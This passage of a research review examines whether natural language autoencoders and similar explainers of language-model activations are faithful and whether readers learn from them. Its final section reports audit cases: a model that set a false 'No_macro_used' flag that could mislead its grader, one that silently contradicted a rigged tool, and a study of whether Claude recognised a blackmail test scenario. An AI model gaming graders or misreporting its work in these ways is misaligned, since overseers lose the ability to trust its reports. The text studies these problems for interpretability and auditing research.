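|---|---|---|
| True: the model is deciding to soften bad news | Same | Bad news becomes blunter |
| Missing | Same | No prediction |
| False: the model is estimating the reader's social class | Same | Bad news stays gentle, but the model adapts less to the reader's class |

In practice, the second clause would usually shift the reconstruction a little. Šekrst and Geld reply that a false clause could move it as close to the original activation as a true one, and so score just as well. An intervention like the one that replaced Texas with California would test the explaining clause directly.

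They see the deletion experiment as support for their view. If the score measured truth, a false claim would be equally useless whether or not it was related to the text. Instead, the claims that mattered most were those closest to the text's subject, and true claims are usually the closest. The experiment also deleted only claims about the input, so it doesn't show whether claims about what a state was doing are true.

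Editing the descriptions changed Claude's behaviour, which could suggest that the words in them are connected to what the states do. Šekrst and Geld accept that the edits worked, but in their view the word "mouse" leads the reconstructor to a different region of the space of activations. The evidence about the state's role came from adding the new direction to Claude and observing what it wrote, not from the reconstruction score. They also question whether the number experiment revealed a belief about which answers earn a reward, since a simple representation of the prompt's instructions would have responded to the edit in the same way.

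This answer succeeds against the score, but the method still has a real advantage. With a reconstructor, a researcher can change one idea in an activation by editing a sentence. Before NLAs, this required constructing suitable prompts or finding the right features. Šekrst and Geld themselves propose a test that uses this advantage. A researcher would edit the explaining clause, for example from "soften bad news" to "state bad news bluntly", and see whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the clause should be marked as untested. If it does, the researcher adds the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activations and checks whether the model delivers bad news more bluntly.

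Identifying an activation and explaining it also overlap more than the example suggests. "The next line will probably end in 'rabbit'" helps identify an activation that encodes the coming rhyme, and it is also a prediction about the model. Training does something to make such claims accurate. It does much less to distinguish a rhyme the model has planned from a rabbit it merely associates with carrots, if nearly the same words would reconstruct both activations.

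### True descriptions against false ones

An experiment by Michael Zhang and Alex Turner came close to testing this argument directly. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) reports that they trained two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, starting one with ordinary summaries and the other with implausible claims but changing nothing else. After training, the FVE was 0.70 for the first and 0.68 for the second, but an AI judge rated 7.6% of the first NLA's claims as plausible and only 0.7% of the second's. Reinforcement learning had reduced the first NLA's share from 21%. The judge's reliability is uncertain, and a plausible claim need not be true. Even so, the two NLAs reconstructed the model's internal states almost equally well, despite a roughly tenfold difference in the share of claims rated plausible.

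Denamganaï's own experiment, in a draft from October 2026, asked whether a description helps to tell a true account of an activation from a false one. It used one released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and 40 conversations with an AI assistant. For each conversation, the verbalizer described one activation near the end, and this description served as the true account. Rather than recruit people to compare it with alternatives, Denamganaï used the reconstructor. It turned each candidate account c into an activation, and the account whose reconstruction pointed in the direction closest to the real activation h won:

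score of c = cos(AR(c), h)

The cosine is 1 when two activations point in exactly the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

When the alternatives were descriptions of other conversations, the true account won all 320 comparisons. In a harder test, the alternative was a copy of the true account in which another language model had changed a single claim and kept nearly all the wording. One such change turned a user's questions about *trademark* compliance into questions about *copyright* compliance. The true account won 60.2% of these comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. With 35 conversations, the standard error was 6.7 percentage points and the 95% interval ran from 47% to 73%, so the result is compatible with chance.

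There was slight evidence that the reconstructor responded to meaning. When software swapped one word without aiming to make a claim false, the true account beat the altered one 48–51% of the time, slightly less often than it beat the false accounts. But wording had a far larger effect. Changing one claim to a false one raised the reconstruction's error by 0.06 degrees on average, while a light paraphrase that kept every claim raised it by 1.78 degrees, about thirty times as much.

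A private code between the two halves of the NLA does not explain the poor result. When an outside model reworded the descriptions without changing their meaning, the typical reconstruction moved only 2.1% as far as it would have if the description had been replaced with one from another conversation. Shuffling the words in the descriptions moved it 15.2% as far.

Denamganaï regards the reconstructor as a best case for a human reader, because it was trained together with the verbalizer and the comparison uses the real activation, which no person can read. This applies only to readers who depend on the description, since a person with the transcript could see at once that the user had asked about trademarks. The 60.2% is therefore not an estimate of how well people would do, and it comes from a single small model.

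The experiment also had to assume that the verbalizer's original description was true. Denamganaï acknowledges this, since nobody can look up what an activation encodes, which is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. The assumption is more doubtful because Lek and colleagues found that the source contradicted or failed to support 93% of the claims from a released NLA for this same subject model. Some of Denamganaï's rival descriptions may therefore have replaced one false claim with another. No reconstructor could be expected to prefer the original in those cases, which would pull the result towards 50%. A cleaner test would start from descriptions that people had checked against the transcript.

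All the altered claims were about the conversation, so the reconstructor might do better or worse on claims about what the model was planning or trying to do.

### Flow-NLA

Lek and colleagues tried to reduce confabulation by changing what the verbalizer is rewarded for. They noticed that the standard loss can fail to reward true and useful information. Suppose an activation could point up, down, left or right with equal probability, and the description correctly narrows this to "left or right". The reconstructor has to output a single direction. If it guesses left, the squared error is 0 when the answer is left and 4 when it is right, for an average of 2. Without the description, the same guess gives errors of 0, 4, 2 and 2 across the four directions, which also average 2, so the verbalizer gets no extra reward for ruling out half the possibilities.

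In general, the lowest error that the reconstructor can reach is

2 − 2‖μ‖

where μ is the average of all the activations that fit the description. Left and right average to zero, just as all four directions do. Any information that leaves this average unchanged goes unrewarded.

In *Flow-NLA*, the reconstructor also receives a blurred copy of the activation and has to remove the blur with the help of the description. The blurred copy is

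x = a × h + b × ε, with a² + b² = 1

where ε is random noise and b sets how much of it there is. If the blurred copy lies between "right" and "up", the description "left or right" now settles the matter. The verbalizer's reward depends on how accurately the reconstructor identifies the noise at many levels of blur. If there is almost no noise, the description is unnecessary, and if there is almost nothing else, the task is close to the old one, so the levels in between matter most.

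The researchers trained both kinds of NLA on three subject models. All judgements came from one language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

| Subject model | Method | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Writing defects per description | True continuation picked from ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Standard | 83.7% | 1.63 | 97.6% |
| | Flow-NLA | 71.9% | 0.99 | 96.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Standard | 77.8% | 1.38 | 96.2% |
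| | Flow-NLA | 60.8% | 0.89 | 96.2% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Standard | 81.3% | 1.50 | 96.0% |
| | Flow-NLA | 72.8% | 0.75 | 95.4% |

Flow-NLA's descriptions contained fewer unsupported claims than the standard method's on every model and were about as useful for picking the continuation. When the judge had to predict from a description whether the subject model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification, Flow-NLA scored about two points higher than the standard method on Gemma, two points lower on Qwen and four points lower on Apertus.

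It is not clear why confabulation fell. The new reward still depends only on recovering the activation, and Lek and colleagues concede that it could also reward unsupported wording. They also mention technical differences between the runs that make it hard to attribute the improvement to the new reward alone. Standard training increases the share of unsupported claims. With the new reward, the share stayed near or below its starting level, so the improvement was mostly in avoiding that increase. Between 61% and 73% of claims still lacked support.

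### Activation oracles and the text-only test

An NLA describes only what the verbalizer happens to mention, whereas an *activation oracle* is a language model that takes in an activation and answers a specific question about it, such as which language the text is in or whether the model believes it is being tested. Researchers train oracles on activations paired with questions whose answers they already know, for instance because they told the subject model to talk about quantum mechanics.

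Anna might prefer to ask direct questions, but a question can suggest its own answer. If she asks whether a model thinks its user is Russian, an oracle can reply with a plausible guess. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore give more weight to claims that a verbalizer makes unprompted. When they trained their own oracles, simple changes to a question's wording shifted scores by up to 10%. When asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, one oracle confidently made up an unrelated story about memorable brand names. The researchers used only one narrow set of training questions, which probably made both problems worse.

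Whether a model answers questions about activations or writes freely about them, it might only be describing the text that the subject model read. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested two methods that came before NLAs. *Patchscopes* inserts an activation into a language model without special training, and *LIT* trains the model to answer questions about activations, as an oracle does. The researchers call information "privileged" if someone can get it from a model's internal states but not by prompting the model.

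They began with questions from earlier studies of these methods, such as which currency a country uses. For comparison, they gave the same language model the original text and the question but no activation. With Llama 3.1, this text-only version was right 64% of the time on average, the same as LIT, while Patchscopes was right 38% of the time. With Ministral, the text-only version scored 68%, compared with 61% for LIT and 27% for Patchscopes. Good results on these questions are therefore no evidence that a method has found anything beyond the text.

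The activations may simply have preserved the input text. Li and colleagues trained another model to recover that text from the activations, then had a language model answer the questions from the recovered text. When it used the activations of every token, this method answered most kinds of question about as accurately as LIT. LIT could have succeeded in the same way, by recovering a country's name and using its own knowledge of currencies.

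To separate the two models' knowledge, the researchers invented people with invented home countries, foods and games, and trained a subject model on their biographies. An ordinary verbalizer had never seen these facts, so it could answer correctly only by reading them from the subject model's activations. It got none right. In further experiments with a larger set of invented people, they trained the verbalizer on such facts as well, and then tried it on a subject model that knew nothing about them:

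| Who knew the invented facts | Patchscopes, range over six topics | LIT, range over six topics |
|---|---|---|
| Only the subject model | 0% | 0% |
| Both models | 18–47% | 15–33% |
| Only the verbalizer | 24–50% | 12–45% |

The last row is the most worrying. The subject model lacked the knowledge being tested there, so a verbalizer that faithfully reported the model's knowledge should have scored zero. The absolute scores are less informative, because each topic in the larger set had at most ten possible answers and a verbalizer that had learned them could have guessed.

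Li and colleagues used models with 8 billion parameters and did not test NLAs. Unlike in their setup, an NLA's verbalizer gets a single activation, from which it can recover much less of the text. It also starts as a copy of the subject model, so the two contain nearly the same knowledge. This removes the mismatch that caused the zeros, but when the verbalizer's description includes a fact from that shared knowledge, Anna can't tell whether the subject model was using the fact at that moment or the verbalizer added it from its own copy.

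Other evidence is mixed on whether the descriptions reveal a model's internal workings or just summarise its input. Denamganaï cites Audrey Anurin's finding that released NLAs largely summarise their input. One model's descriptions remained usable by another model's reconstructor, though roughly 20–60% of the gains from reinforcement learning were lost. That would be surprising if the descriptions were mostly about the first model's private workings. However, Adam Karvonen and colleagues, who introduced activation oracles, recovered secrets that researchers had trained into a model and that appeared nowhere in the conversation. An NLA did something similar in Anthropic's auditing game.

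Denamganaï proposes a test that a verbalizer could not pass by summarizing the transcript. Researchers would run the subject model twice on the same transcript and push its internal state in a different direction each time, for example towards one personality and then towards another. The transcript would not show which run was which, so a verbalizer whose descriptions reliably distinguished the two would have to be using the activations.

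## Experiments with people: what readers of AI-written explanations learn

An explanation can pass every test against the model even if readers learn nothing from it. Researchers usually test what readers have learned by asking them to predict what the subject model will do. *Simulatability* is how well people can do this, and an explanation is useful in this sense if people predict the model better with it than without it. This is close to the philosophers' requirement that a person who understands can deal with new cases.

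In *forward simulation*, a person sees a new input and predicts the model's output, as when Ben is asked about Tom and Lucy's ticket. In *counterfactual simulation*, the person sees an input and the model's output, then predicts the output for an edited version of the input. For example, she might predict whether the model will still answer "Mary" after someone adds "Mary had a good day".

### Thirty-two students and five kinds of explanation

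People can score well on such a test without understanding the model. Some explanations include the model's output, so a reader can copy it. Most models are usually right, so a reader can also score well by solving the task and ignoring the explanation. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tried to rule out both. They used equal numbers of cases where the model was right and wrong, and in the forward test they asked readers about different examples from the ones they had explained.

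They recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, and ten of them came back for a second test with new material. After exclusions, there were 39 tests and 2,166 predictions. One subject model judged whether film reviews were positive, and another judged from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Both were small neural networks, and ordinary programs produced the explanations:

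- LIME lists the words or facts that most affected the output, with a weight for each.
- Anchor gives a rule, such as "the review contains this word", under which the output will very probably stay the same.
- Prototype shows the most similar example that the model has learned to compare inputs with.
- Decision Boundary shows a series of small edits that ends by changing the output.
- Composite combines all four.

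In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and repeated their predictions, without being able to look back at the examples. In the counterfactual test, they predicted the model's outputs for edited inputs, first without explanations of the original inputs and then with those explanations in view.

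The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after students received explanations. The two middle columns and the two right-hand columns are two ways of dividing the same predictions.

| | Film reviews | Income records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy before | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
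| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only the two changes in bold were statistically significant, and even those were imprecise, with margins of about nine points either way. At the study's 5% threshold, about one of twenty comparisons would look significant by chance if no method helped. No group took the test twice without explanations, so practice may account for some of the gains. But most changes were close to zero, so practice probably didn't help much.

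Prototype's results are the most interesting for Anna. Students predicted better while they had Prototype's explanations in front of them, but no better in the forward test, where they had to apply what they had learned to new inputs. Hase and Bansal suggest that the explanations may help only when people can see them next to the input. The forward test was also hard on memory, as some students complained, so the result isn't clear evidence that they had learned nothing. But it is what we would expect if people were using an explanation without learning much from it.

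The students also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed them why the model had given its output. Their ratings didn't reliably predict whether they would get the next question right. On film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 went with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. Composite explanations got some of the highest ratings but didn't clearly help.

In one failure, the model had judged the review "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" to be positive, and Anchor explained this with the single word "bittersweet". The edited review replaced "bittersweet" with "teary". Anchor's rule covers only reviews that contain "bittersweet", so it gave students no way to tell how the model would judge the edited one. Across all the methods, only 7 of 13 predictions were right after students had seen an explanation.

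The methods behind these results are now dated, but the results weren't unusual for their time. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) describes another study in which highlighting parts of a picture didn't help people predict how a model would answer questions about it.

### An apartment with three bathrooms

Someone who audits a model also has to notice when it is wrong. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) studied both abilities in four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people recruited online.

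Participants estimated the prices of apartments in New York with help from a model. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same estimates from the model, and only the model's presentation differed. It used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and people could either see its formula or not. In the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, another group had no model.

People who saw the two-fact formula were much better than the other groups at guessing the model's estimates, so by the usual measure they understood the model best. But they did not follow its estimates any more closely than people who saw neither the formula nor a short list of facts, although doing so would have helped. On ordinary apartments, participants with a model did better than those without one, but worse than if they had copied its answers.

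The researchers then showed them an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its estimate was far too high. People who saw a formula had the information they needed to find the mistake, but they stayed closer to the bad estimate than people who didn't see one. The same thing happened in a second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to match the rest of the country.

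The likely reason is that the formula drew attention away from the apartment. In the third experiment, people estimated all the prices before they saw the model, and those who then saw a formula corrected the model's mistakes better than their counterparts in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some participants got a note pointing out that an apartment was unusual, and for them the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. Anna could apply this by reading a transcript and writing down her interpretation before she opens the explainer's account.

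This is also evidence of *over-reliance*, following a system's advice when one would do better without it. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people with a model gave worse estimates than people without one. The same participants had relied on the model too little for ordinary apartments, so they needed to know when to trust it, and simply telling them to trust it more or less would not have solved the problem.

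The formula in these experiments accurately and completely described a very simple model. If people overlook a mistake even with such an explanation, a partly false explanation of a language model is unlikely to make mistakes easier to notice.

### When GPT-4 explains its own answers

Explanations in fluent English might still teach more than weights and formulas. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested this with GPT-4, which is now an old model. GPT-4 answered yes-or-no questions that require some reasoning, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, and explained its answers. Participants predicted its answer to a related question twice, once knowing only its original answer and once also knowing its explanation. They rated their confidence in each prediction from 1 to 5.

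The 28 volunteers' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 when they saw explanations, while their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. The accuracy gain amounts to about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which may be due to chance. Hong and Roth describe it as modest and uneven, and acknowledge that their study was too small to measure small effects well. Some of the extra confidence may have come from seeing the question a second time.

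Accuracy depended on how the researchers had changed the question. When they added background facts, the explanations raised accuracy from 76% to 82%. When they reversed an assumption, the explanations raised it from 36% to 40%, which is still worse than guessing. People were evidently using a rule of thumb that misled them on these questions, and the explanations did little to correct it.

Participants also wrote down the reasons for their predictions. Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that GPT-4 then applied to the next question. They helped less when the new question changed a condition that the explanation hadn't mentioned. Some explanations misled participants, such as one that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, from which a participant concluded that GPT-4 would judge police work dangerous. Hong and Roth say that persuasive details like this one,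 which didn't determine the model's next answer, could make people abandon a correct prediction.

This experiment tests whether readers can use a fluent explanation to make a correct prediction, a question that also arises in automated interpretability. It doesn't test automated interpretability itself, because GPT-4 was explaining its own answers without access to its activations. More faithful explanations might have helped more, but readers would still have had to work out which details mattered.

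### Language models as stand-ins for readers

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers often let a language model play the reader. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), for example, trains a second model to predict the subject model's outputs and scores an explanation by

simulatability = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without them

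The paper justifies this by citing earlier evidence that such scores correlate with people's judgements of how useful explanations are. Hong and Roth's results are less reassuring, because explanations from GPT-4 and other models helped their weaker AI judge gain about 30 points and their stronger one about 15, compared with 2 for people. On questions that both answered, an AI judge and a person made the same yes-or-no prediction only about 60% of the time. The gains aren't strictly comparable, because the AI judges could decline to predict and the explanations may have made them more willing to guess. Still, testing only AI readers would have led researchers to greatly overestimate how much people learned.

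AI readers may also ignore the explanation. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, had language models predict the outputs of systems that sort texts into categories, such as the profession of the person in a biography. Half the test cases were ones where the system was wrong. A reader that always gave the *true* category would therefore score 50%. But with no examples and no explanations, the AI readers scored above 70% on several sets of texts:

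0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 40% = 70%

So even if participants predicted every correct output, they must also have predicted at least 40% of the system's mistakes, probably because they found the same texts misleading. This left little room for explanations to improve their predictions. For one set of professions, a method that described the system's concept of a dentist with words such as "Scholarship" and "Professor" did exactly as well as one that used "Dentistry" and "teeth".

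Useless explanations can still score well under the obvious remedy, which is to replace the category names with "Class 0" and "Class 1" so that readers have to learn from the explanations what each class is. Poché and colleagues showed this with explanations that just named the predicted category, such as "surgeon" for an output of "surgeon". These contained nothing about how the system decides, but they beat every real method because readers could learn from them what "Class 0" stood for.

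The researchers found that explanations still helped most of the AI readers slightly, most clearly where the categories were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance. People can take the same shortcut, which is why Hase and Bansal balanced right and wrong outputs. However, an AI reader may share the subject model's mistakes, so its success is weak evidence that Anna would succeed.

### Feeling that one understands

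Hong and Roth's volunteers became more confident without becoming much more accurate. Psychologists have long known that people overrate their understanding of how things work. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the original experiments, which Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published in 2002. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood 48 things, such as a zip or a can opener. They then wrote out step by step how four of these work, and rated themselves lower afterwards. Rozenblit and Keil called the mistake the *illusion of explanatory depth*, and found that it was larger for mechanisms than for facts (such as capital cities), film plots, or procedures (such as cooking pasta).

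One explanation is that people confuse different kinds of understanding. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works but wants to know how to connect a phone to it, not how short-range radio works. A person who can operate the speaker may conclude from that alone that she understands the device. According to *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, people also assume that if they understand what they can observe, they understand the mechanism underneath. A reader of feature labels could make both mistakes. She may know which label to look up when a model misbehaves, and what usually happens when the feature is active, without knowing how the feature produces that behaviour.

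Easy access to explanations seems to make the illusion worse. In experiments that Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil published in 2015, people who had just looked up explanations on the internet rated themselves better able to explain unrelated topics than people who hadn't. They seemed to count what they could find as something they knew. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* extends this to asking an AI system questions, and adds that people may take a shallow explanation for a deep one if they regard its source as an authority. Mark Steyvers and colleagues reported in 2025 that longer explanations from a language model made people more confident in its answers, even when those answers were no more accurate.

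Fisher's participants were rating their ability to explain things themselves, and searching for one topic had given them no new information about the others. Defenders of extended cognition, who think a tool can be part of a person's mind, could argue that the participants were right to count the internet among their resources, but these two facts weaken that argument.

Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett argued in a 2024 article that AI tools could lead scientists to produce more while understanding less. Besides the illusion of explanatory depth, they warned that scientists might think they were exploring every reasonable hypothesis when they were exploring only those their tools could test. If an interpretability agent lists five hypotheses about a head for Anna and eliminates four, she may think the fifth is proven, even if the right one was never on the list. Their argument is about what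 could happen, and the experiments on zips and search engines support it only indirectly.

Rozenblit and Keil's procedure also suggests a simple precaution. Before Anna signs a report, she could close the explainer and write out step by step how the circuit works. If she gets stuck, she understands the circuit less well than she thought.

### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

The best evidence that people can learn from an AI system's internals comes from chess. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned the game by playing against itself and plays better than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched its activations for directions that represented ideas absent from human play. They kept only the ideas that another AI system could learn from examples, assuming people would be more likely to learn these too.

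For each idea, the researchers collected chess positions that illustrated it, together with AlphaZero's solutions. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, first tried to solve some of the positions unaided, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried to solve new positions based on the same ideas. All four scored higher on the new positions than on the first ones, by 6 to 42 percentage points.

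In the last phase, the grandmasters had no access to AlphaZero's solutions, so their success must have come from what they could now do themselves. The positions were also new, so remembering the old solutions would not have been enough. In Hills's terms, this is the barn and not the house. It is a stricter test than predicting a model's output while an explanation is available.

The numbers are small, however. On a set of 16 positions, one more correct answer raises a player's score by 6 percentage points. The study also compared players' scores with their own earlier scores, not with those of grandmasters who had practised without AlphaZero's solutions, so some of the improvement could have come from getting used to this kind of puzzle. Players failed to learn some of what they were shown. In the published version, Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) call the study preliminary and a proof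 of concept.

It is also unclear how far the result carries over to other readers and subjects. The grandmasters learned from worked examples by drawing on a lifetime of chess, and nobody has comparable experience of a language model's activations. The grandmasters also learned to play more like AlphaZero, which is different from learning how AlphaZero chooses its moves. That difference doesn't matter to someone who wants to play better chess, but an auditor needs to know how the model makes its choices.

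### A model that teaches its user

The grandmasters all saw the same kind of fixed material, whereas a good tutor would find out what each pupil already knew and adjust. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that language models should do this when they explain themselves. In *agentic interpretability*, the subject model explains itself in a conversation of several turns, forming a picture of what the user knows and taking the initiative in helping her understand the model. Despite the similar name, this is different from using an interpretability agent.

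One imagined example is a chess program that detects that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slower, positional play. It would introduce an unfamiliar idea through puzzles just beyond the player's current ability, and the player could ask questions. In another, researchers change a model's internal states while it describes what is happening, much as neurosurgeons talk to an awake patient during brain surgery. If the model's description conflicted with what the researchers found by intervening, they would know that the model was either mistaken or lying.

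Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a conversation covers only what the user and the model happen to discuss, so it may miss important behaviour, and a deceptive model could steer the user away from it. For audits of deception or hidden goals, they recommend methods that don't rely on the model's cooperation. Even an honest model may be unable to explain its own behaviour accurately. The user also gets a conversation instead of something that others can inspect, although she could ask for a written summary.

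Evaluation is also harder, because two people will ask different questions and so receive different explanations. This makes it difficult to repeat an experiment or say what caused an improvement. Kim and colleagues propose testing whether the user can predict the model's behaviour in new cases after the conversation. They expect AI stand-ins for users to be a helpful and inexpensive guide during development, but later results from Poché and colleagues are a reason to be cautious about relying on them.

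An advantage of the proposal is that dialogue, unlike a label, can reveal what a pupil has misunderstood. But the evidence for the proposal is thin. An earlier system, *InterroLang* (2023), explained a language model's outputs through dialogue. Its makers tested it by having six people, four of whom had co-written the paper, guess the outputs after reading the explanations.

### With the explainer, without it, and with a false explanation

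None of the people in these experiments read an interpretability agent's reports or a verbalizer's descriptions, and none of the experiments mixed a false explanation with true ones to test whether readers would notice. An experiment that used such reports or descriptions and included false ones could distinguish readers' understanding from their dependence on the explanations.

Suppose participants study a set of circuits with an explainer's help. They then predict the results of interventions, such as whether the model's answer will change if someone disables a particular head. Ordinary software runs the interventions and records the right answers. Each person makes predictions under three conditions:

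- with the explainer available and its explanations intact;
- without the explainer, but with her own notes and the raw measurements;
- with the explainer available, after the researchers have replaced an explanation with a false one that implies the wrong prediction.

If every question has two possible answers, guessing gives 50%. With invented numbers, Anna, Ben and Clara might score as follows:

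| | With the explainer | Without it | With a false explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| Ben | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| Clara | 90% | 80% | 75% |

An employer who tested Anna, Ben and Clara only with the explainer would think them equally good. Without it, Anna can only guess, so her 90% came from the tool. Ben has learned a good deal, but he drops 45 points when the explanation is false, more than Anna does. He understands the circuits but still defers to the explainer when it contradicts what he knows, like the people who could see the formula and missed the third bathroom. Clara uses the explainer when it helps and overrules it when it is wrong.

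Each false explanation has to conflict with something available to the reader. Otherwise nobody could detect it, and accepting it would be no sign of poor understanding. The agent's claim that head 9.9 passes on only position and structure is a good candidate, because the agent's own measurements contradicted it. False explanations also have to be rare, because people who expect to be tricked will read more suspiciously than they do at work. If one explanation in twenty is false, someone who reads forty will see only two false ones. A hundred participants would then give 200 observations, enough to estimate the group's average, but individual scores, such as those for Anna, Ben and Clara, would need many more questions per person.

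A comparison group should study the raw measurements for the same length of time and take the same tests, so that researchers don't mistake improvement from practice for learning from the explanations. Participants should also commit to a prediction before they see the result, because it is easy to read a result and feel that one would have predicted it. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, recommends similar discipline to scientists, arguing that preregistration and formal models expose gaps that people otherwise overlook.

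The researchers can run this experiment on a feature that nobody has studied. They can measure what an intervention does to the feature, then write a false explanation that implies a different result. They would know that the implied result is wrong even without knowing the right explanation, so they could test readers on the parts of large models where people are most likely to need an explainer.

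## Records of use: AI explainers in audits and research

AI companies already use explainers to audit their models. Their published accounts describe what an explainer wrote, what people did next and what they found. These accounts can show that an explanation led someone to a real fault. They are much weaker evidence of how often explanations mislead people, because companies have little reason to write up leads that went nowhere, and nobody can report a fault that everyone missed. Most of the detailed accounts come from Anthropic, which built both the explainer and the models being audited.

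### Russian answers to English questions

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, its staff noticed that early versions sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Spanish or Arabic. In one conversation, the user wrote entirely in English and mentioned vodka, and the model replied in Russian.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined a case in which a model answered a prompt containing the word "vodka" in Russian. They used a verbalizer to describe the model's activations along the prompt, and the descriptions referred to Russian before "vodka" appeared. The descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a non-native speaker whose first language was Russian. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. This showed, without relying on the verbalizer, that "vodka" wasn't necessary for the Russian response.

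The researchers examined four more conversations, in which the model had switched to Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In all five, the descriptions mentioned the right language well before the model used it, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. The researchers suspected that the training data included examples in which someone had translated a user's question into English, say from Russian, but had forgotten to translate the reply. A model trained on many such examples would do best by learning to infer the user's actual language from faint cues and answer in it. The researchers later found training data that matched this description.

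At this point, a person no longer needs the verbalizer. She can look at an English question with a Russian answer and see that the pair is faulty, even if every sentence that led her to it was a confabulation. She can also apply the explanation to new cases. She would expect the model to slip into Japanese too, for example, if the data contained half-translated Japanese conversations. This is close to what Hills requires for understanding why.

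It is less certain that the faulty data caused the model's behaviour. Confirming this would require training the model without those examples to see whether the switching stopped. The paper claims only that the data corroborated the hypothesis, while Anthropic's announcement describes it as the data "that caused this". The researchers also chose the five conversations because the model had switched languages in them. To use the descriptions as a warning, an auditor would need to know how often they mention Russian when the model then answers in English.

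### A rigged calculator and a false flag

In another case from the same audit, the user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool. The right answer was 491, but the auditors had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy, despite instructions to report results accurately.

The verbalizer's descriptions suggested that the model had computed 491 before calling the tool and later returned to that answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this with an attribution graph. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem, and they outweighed a feature for the tool's 92.

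The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had registered the conflict, not that it had planned to deceive anyone. The timing somewhat supports this interpretation. However, the graph is evidence only about where the number came from, so an auditor still depends on the verbalizer to judge whether the model was lying.

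The audit of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, produced a similar mixture. The model had to write a script without macros. It used one anyway, and at the top of the script it set a variable called "No_macro_used" to "True". Anyone who can read the script can see that the flag is false. The descriptions also attributed to the model the idea that the flag might mislead whoever graded the task. They may be right, but the script isn't enough to confirm a motive, because a model that set the flag first and resorted to a macro later would have left the same script.

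### Whether Claude knew it was being tested

Companies test how a model behaves when it has an opportunity to do harm, but these tests are less informative if the model recognises them as tests. In one test, Claude learns that an engineer called Kyle is about to have it replaced and that he is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail him and never mentioned a test, but the verbalizer's output was "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

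Nobody can check this sentence against Claude's beliefs, because a model's beliefs can't be observed. Claude's written reasoning can't show whether it is true either, because the question is what Claude left out of that reasoning. The researchers also couldn't plant the answer in advance, because they wanted to study a suspicion the model had formed by itself.

They therefore looked for indirect evidence. For each transcript, they took 50 random tokens from Claude's response, generated a description at each, and had an AI grader decide whether the description referred to a test. If at least one did, they counted the transcript as showing awareness of a test. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and found that the grader agreed with them 97% of the time. This is evidence that the grader read the descriptions correctly, but it doesn't show that the descriptions were true.

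Anthropic reports that, by this measure, Claude showed awareness of being tested in 16% of transcripts from a test for destructive actions during coding, and on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. The figure was under 1% for real conversations on claude.ai. Ten of the 16 tests had rates above 5%, and in seven of those ten, Claude never mentioned being tested.

These percentages are hard to interpret because a transcript counts as aware if any one of its 50 descriptions mentions a test. If the verbalizer wrongly mentioned a test once in a thousand descriptions, the rule would still count about 5% of transcripts as aware. Real false alarms may be rarer. Among 50 transcripts of Anthropic's own staff using Claude to write code, the method flagged two. Both were about designing evaluations, so the descriptions probably reflected the subject of the conversation rather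 than a belief that it was a test.

The researchers then made three changes that ought to raise or lower Claude's suspicion. In each case, the share of aware transcripts moved in the expected direction:

| Change | Result | Could a summary of the text give the same result? |
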